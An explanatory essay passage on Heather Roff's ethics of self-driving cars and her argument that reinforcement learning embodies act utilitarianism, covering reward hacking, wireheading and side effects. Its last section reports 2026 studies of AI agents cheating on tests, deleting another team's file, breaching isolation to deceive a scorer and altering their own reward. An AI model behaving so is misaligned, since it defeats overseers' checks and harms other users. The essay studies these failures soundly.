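Roff also asked how self-driving cars would affect society. The consultancy Deloitte had predicted that shops would send self-driving cars to customers' homes. Roff replied that companies would have little reason to serve "food deserts", poor districts far from a supermarket, because residents might not be able to afford delivery. If strangers share driverless cars, someone may want to install cameras to deter harassment. Cities might build overpasses or even electric fences to keep pedestrians off the road. Drawing on Michel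 Foucault's work on how institutions shape what people regard as normal, she warned that such changes would influence where people go and how they behave. She gave little evidence of how likely these possibilities were, but they would affect many people who never come near a trolley-like crash.

### What her critics get right

Lin defended trolley cases, even unrealistic ones, as a way to isolate assumptions about whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting someone die. Roff accepted that philosophers design such cases to test intuitions, but denied that this makes them suitable for every purpose. Their disagreement is smaller than her title suggests. Santa Clara University quotes an article in which Lin calls the problem a great teaching tool for engineers but warns that its "iconic status" can keep people from considering other dilemmas.

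Nyholm distinguishes direct and indirect uses of the comparison. It is directly useful if trolley cases raise issues that also matter for cars, and indirectly useful if listing the differences shows what matters about cars, such as risk and legal responsibility. Nyholm thinks it is always at least indirectly useful, and recommends it as one method among several. Roff's paper is a good example of the indirect use, because she reaches her own questions by showing where the trolley case doesn't fit.

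Basl and Behrends offer the best correction. They agree with Roff that engineers shouldn't copy a trolley verdict into a car, but they think trolley cases can still help test a general principle, such as saving as many lives as possible, which engineers would then apply to the whole training programme. To use invented numbers, suppose a car trained mainly to avoid danger meets 10 unavoidable crashes and kills five people in each. Another car, trained heavily on such crashes, kills one person in each but drives worse otherwise and meets 60 of them. The first car makes the worse choice in every crash but kills 50 people instead of 60, so a team that wants to save lives should build that one.

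Ordinary driving can also involve a trolley-like trade-off. Ethics Alarms (2017), a blog, quotes a press report on a 2014 Google patent for a car that moves away from a truck in the next lane and closer to a smaller car on the other side. This may protect the passengers by putting other people at greater risk. If such a manoeuvre prevented two passenger deaths per million uses and caused one death among other road users, ten million uses would save about 20 people and kill about 10. Nobody could predict the result of any single use, but the total would be fairly predictable. Roff objected that trolley cases "fail to scale", and here the trade-off appears only because the engineers' choice applies to millions of trips.

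The comparison still isn't exact, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It also matters who created the danger. Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both think a reckless road user may have to bear more of the risk than a careful one, whereas the people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, uses a similar idea in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). Under his rule, the car should do everything it can to avoid hitting a cyclist who swerves in front of it, but must not swerve into someone who was obeying the law. He also points out that a car will do something in a dilemma even if nobody planned for one. Roff's weights therefore include some answers to trolley questions, whether or not the engineers thought about them.

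### What self-driving cars use now

Self-driving cars do make sequences of decisions under uncertainty, as Roff expected, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) doesn't mention POMDPs, her choice of model. It describes a large model that combines sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo trains this model partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties in simulation. A company could also simulate thousands of trolley cases without hurting anyone, though it would still have to decide which outcome to reward.

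Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks them. So engineers now make some of the moral choices by writing fixed rules. In the braking example, a rule against driving on when the chance of a pedestrian is above 20% would make the car brake even if the weights favoured driving on.

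The method Roff cited is also used on the road. Edwin Olson, one of its inventors, runs May Mobility, and Tech Brew (2025) describes a ride in one of the company's minivans with nobody behind the wheel. The van stopped for a garbage truck that a human driver might have gone around, and waited until the truck moved. EVMagz reports that a newer version of the method adds deep learning and that the company's vehicles have driven more than 1.1 million autonomous miles.

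Other companies rely increasingly on a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports. Such a network may contain no explicit penalty for braking that an outsider could inspect. Its trade-offs come from its training data and objective, which makes it harder for engineers to explain them openly, as Roff wanted.

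## Does reinforcement learning make an AI system a utilitarian?

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argued that engineers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning also give it a moral theory, usually without noticing. This theory is hedonistic act utilitarianism, under which the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. Roff thought this explains several of the failures that AI safety researchers worry about, because philosophers had found the same faults in utilitarianism long before.

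Roff probably wrote much of the paper in 2017 or 2018. She planned to submit it for peer review in 2018, and its first footnote refers to a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2017, to which she was invited. She posted it to the preprint server arXiv only in 2020, under her Johns Hopkins, Brookings and Cambridge affiliations. The posted version is unfinished, with some footnotes blank and others containing only the word "CITATION".

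### The learner and the utilitarian

Roff's paper has no equations, but they make her comparison easier to check. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the standard objective. The learner should act so as to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 (0.9 in the maze example). An act utilitarian should choose the act that maximises the expected value of

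w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is the well-being of one of the n people whom the act affects.

Roff compared reinforcement learning with utilitarianism part by part. Reward corresponds to pleasure and pain, which a utilitarian uses to judge what is good but which are not moral ideas themselves. The value function corresponds to the long-run good, and the policy to the utilitarian's procedure for deciding what to do. She added that both theories leave open how far ahead to look.

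Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism also both treat the world as separate from whoever acts in it. Roff called this the "billiard ball model", after a theory of international relations in which states are the balls and the international system is the table. The table limits where the balls can go, but the balls don't change the table. In chess, for example, an opponent's move to e5 doesn't turn the board into a nine-by-nine grid. The learner's goal also comes from outside, and the learner can't change it. Roff contrasted this with constructivism, the view that people and social structures shape each other, and warned that more powerful systems might reshape both their surroundings and their rewards.

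Roff overstated the separation. A chess move changes the position, and the new position affects every later choice. The usual model assumes that the rules by which the environment responds and gives out rewards are fixed. Her warning is still sound, because a system that can rewrite its own score breaks that assumption.

Roff classed reinforcement learning with act utilitarianism rather than rule utilitarianism. Act utilitarians choose whichever act looks best, but such acts can add up to something bad. A person in a hurry may think it best to push into a queue, but if everyone did so there would be no queue. Rule utilitarians therefore tell people to follow the rules that produce the most well-being when people generally follow them, even if breaking one would sometimes do more good. Critics call this "rule worship", but rule utilitarians who make an exception whenever it would help become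 act utilitarians. Roff thought rule utilitarianism usually collapsed in this way.

For a single learner, the distinction hardly matters, because the best policy picks the best act in each situation. It matters more when a company runs thousands of copies of one system, because they may all push into the queue at once.

### Old objections and the cleaning robot

Roff took her safety problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A cleaning robot (not her example) shows how several of them arise. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each piece of dirt it collects, and there are 10 pieces on the floor. Collecting each piece once earns 10. If the robot then dumps 5 pieces back on the floor and collects them again, and does this three times, it earns 10 + 3 × 5 = 25, ignoring discounting, but the floor is no cleaner than if it had collected each piece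 once.

The designer wanted a clean floor but rewarded collecting dirt, which is only a means to that end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will bring it about.

Dumping dirt to collect it again is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Roff argued that it looks like cheating only from the designer's point of view, because the instruction to maximise reward allows it. She compared it to Jeremy Bentham's remark that pushpin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. If a father plays pushpin all day and ignores his children, we object because we have another goal in mind for him.

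In a more extreme case, called wireheading, a system takes over the reward signal itself. Roff cited Ring and Orseau, who found that learners able to alter their own inputs would do so. She compared this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives anyone who plugs in the best possible feelings. Nozick used it to argue that a good life needs more than pleasure.

Side effects come from what the reward leaves out. If the reward covers only dirt, the robot can break a vase while cleaning without losing any reward. Roff compared this to the trouble utilitarians have with rights. John Stuart Mill based rights on general utility, and she objected that rights then depend on what the majority finds important. She thought a reinforcement learning system was in an even worse position than a human utilitarian, who at least has moral feelings, an education and other people to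 learn from.

Teaching the system its user's values wouldn't solve this. Roff imagined a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people. An assistant that shared this person's values would help plan the pinching, so it would also need moral values and a way to decide between those and the user's.

She also listed distributional shift, which happens when a system encounters conditions unlike those it was trained in, but she didn't work out a parallel. This problem is hard to blame on utilitarianism, because a robot trained on wooden floors may mistake a patterned carpet for dirt whatever moral theory its designer holds.

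### Her remedies

Roff mainly suggested constraining what a system may do. She took the idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote of devices for "countering such specific evils". Suppose the robot's designer sets a fine of 1 for each piece of dirt it dumps. The dumping plan now earns 25 − 15 = 10, the same as cleaning without dumping, so the reward favors neither. A fine of 2 would bring the plan down to −5, but the designer would have to find a high enough fine for every possible trick. A ban on dumping removes the plan altogether, however much it would earn. But bans also need to be defined carefully, because a robot that may not empty its container might still knock over a flowerpot and collect the soil.

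She also considered giving a system several objectives. The system would then need a principled way to settle conflicts between them, and she thought averaging them did not guarantee the best outcome. A value such as fairness might have to override the others.

Her last idea was satiation: the system gets a signal that it has "had enough" reward, as a moderate person knows when to stop. If the robot could earn at most 10, it would gain nothing by dumping. Roff distinguished satiation from "satisficing", which she described as a form of averaging. But "satisficing" usually means accepting an option that is good enough, which is close to her proposal.

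### Where the comparison fails

The utilitarian formula adds up everyone's well-being, while the learner's formula adds up a single signal over time, which may have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Roff herself said that utilitarianism is not egoism, yet several of her examples are about selfish people. Someone who pushes into a queue because their own time feels more valuable is ignoring the delay to everyone behind, which an act utilitarian would count. The father with his pushpin, and anyone who enters the experience machine and abandons people who need them, also ignore effects on others that an act utilitarian would count.

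A utilitarian would also object to the robot's trick, since nobody is better off when it collects the same dirt four times. The classic complaint against utilitarianism is that maximising well-being can be wrong, for example if it means killing one person to save five. In reward hacking, the system maximises a number that no longer tracks well-being. A learner would be a utilitarian only if its designers made the reward track everyone's welfare. That supports Roff's separate claim that designing a reward is a moral choice.

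Maximising a utility function doesn't commit a system to utilitarianism in the ordinary sense. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a utility function can express rules. The designer scores each possible course of events by how many rules the system breaks and how serious they are. The system then maximises its score by keeping the rules, and it can still choose when every option breaks one. Hibbard calls this utilitarian ethics, but that use of the term is broad enough to cover people who think lying is always wrong.

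Roff anticipated the objection that "utility" in mathematics and "utility" in ethics are separate ideas. She replied that the mathematical idea came from Bentham through economics and game theory and has the same content, but a term's origin doesn't determine its current meaning. Her stronger argument was that people have many values, some of which may be impossible to compare. A utility function requires a complete ranking of outcomes, so it can't represent preferences that leave some outcomes unranked. Hibbard answers that a system with such preferences may be unable to choose, and that powerful AI will probably force people to settle these comparisons anyway.

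Daswani and Leike partly support Roff's mapping, since they equate reward with pleasure but not with happiness. They leave aside whether a machine feels anything. If an engineer adds 5 to every reward in a task that never ends, the learner's total rises but its best choices stay the same, so the total is a poor measure of how well things are going for the learner. They define happiness as the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value the learner had expected. In the maze, a learner two moves from the exit expects a value of 8. It moves, receives −1 and reaches a square worth 10, so its happiness is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 0. If it had expected only 5, its happiness would be 3. A learner that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however much reward it collects.

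Daswani and Leike's evidence from people is inconclusive. In data from a smartphone experiment with 18,420 participants, they found a correlation of 0.56 between their measure and reported happiness, compared with 0.59 for total reward. The distinction also matters only to utilitarians who, unlike Bentham, separate happiness from pleasure.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, questioned whether a trained system aims at reward. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its tendency to do so, but the robot need not come to value the reward. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Turner's argument deals mainly with methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model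 of the environment. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagreed and thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms.

In her paper, Roff called maximising reward the learner's goal, but she also wrote that the learner maximises "not in any teleological sense, but purely by trial and error". The second description is closer to Turner's.

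### Gabriel's alternative

Iason Gabriel, the DeepMind philosopher who had commented on Roff's trolley paper, approached the problem differently. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he separated the moral question of which values to give an AI system from the technical question of how to build them in. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he distinguished two aims. The "minimalist" aim is to tie AI to some plausible set of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the "maximalist" aim is to give it the correct or best values for a whole society or the world. Roff was arguing against a maximalist aim, the greatest good for the greatest number, and her constraints suit the minimalist one.

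Gabriel thought the main task was to find fair principles that people could accept despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true moral theory. This gives an answer to the pinching case, because the people who would be pinched could hardly accept a principle that allowed it. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) add that most technical work is about one person with one AI system, and that researchers also need to think about aligning AI with society.

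### Project Phronemos

Roff was also exploring an approach based on virtue. Her CV lists an undated $200,000 grant from DeepMind for "Project Phronemos: Creating a Practically Wise Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The grant is the largest on the CV, but the entry doesn't describe the project. Her draft "Artificial Practical Wisdom: A Virtue Ethics Approach to Ethical Artificial Intelligent Agents" may have come out of it, but no publication from either the project or the draft seems to be available.

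The project's name presumably comes from *phronimos*, Aristotle's word for a person with practical wisdom, who can tell what a particular situation calls for. *EudAImonia*, an article on virtue ethics and AI, explains that practical wisdom directs people to the right point between excess and deficiency, as courage lies between recklessness and cowardice. Because circumstances vary so much, people learn virtue mainly through practice and by imitating someone admirable, and less by memorising principles. A practically wise cleaning robot would understand what cleaning is for, so it wouldn't need a fine or a ban to stop it from dumping dirt.

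It is unclear how closely Roff thought a machine could resemble Aristotle's wise person. In 2019 she denied that an AI system could ever be a moral agent, which a wise person certainly is. Perhaps she meant a system that acts as a wise person would, while people remain responsible for it. "Expected Utilitarianism" doesn't clarify this much, because it mentions virtue ethics only briefly. It calls virtue ethics a form of consequentialism, though most philosophers treat the two as rivals.

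Others have since taken up the idea. Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could, in principle, make wise judgement calls in Aristotle's sense, and use autonomous weapons as an example. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) focuses on metacognition, a system's ability to monitor and manage its own reasoning. Better metacognition should help with distributional shift by making AI more reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

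### How AI agents behave in 2026

Roff predicted that more sophisticated agents would be more likely to find ways to earn reward that their designers hadn't foreseen. Reward hacking is common, but the most capable agents are not always the worst. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, and the 4.1% figure for Claude Opus 5.5 has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But all these companies use reinforcement learning, so such large differences would be surprising if maximising reward made cheating inevitable.

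One test case resembles Roff's account of side effects. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal also describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

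Agents also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A pure maximiser would have little reason to copy a method that had just failed, so this looks more like imitation.

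In a later essay, Turner argues that nearly all the cheating seen so far is "specification gaming", in which a system finds an unintended way to do well on a task, as a coding agent might by writing the expected test answers into its program. Seeking reward for its own sake seems much rarer. Claude altered its own reward function in 8 of the 33,000 trials in which Anthropic gave it the chance. But different motives can produce the same behaviour, and Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

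Roff's comparison leaves out that developers can also train a system on reasons. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It therefore combines constraints like Roff's with an attempt to teach judgement.

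Such training might carry over to new situations better than a list of bans. A system that has learned only to avoid particular bad acts may not avoid new ones, but it might if it has also learned why those acts are bad. Stories about AI systems behaving well might help too, just as Aristotle's learners benefit from having someone to imitate.
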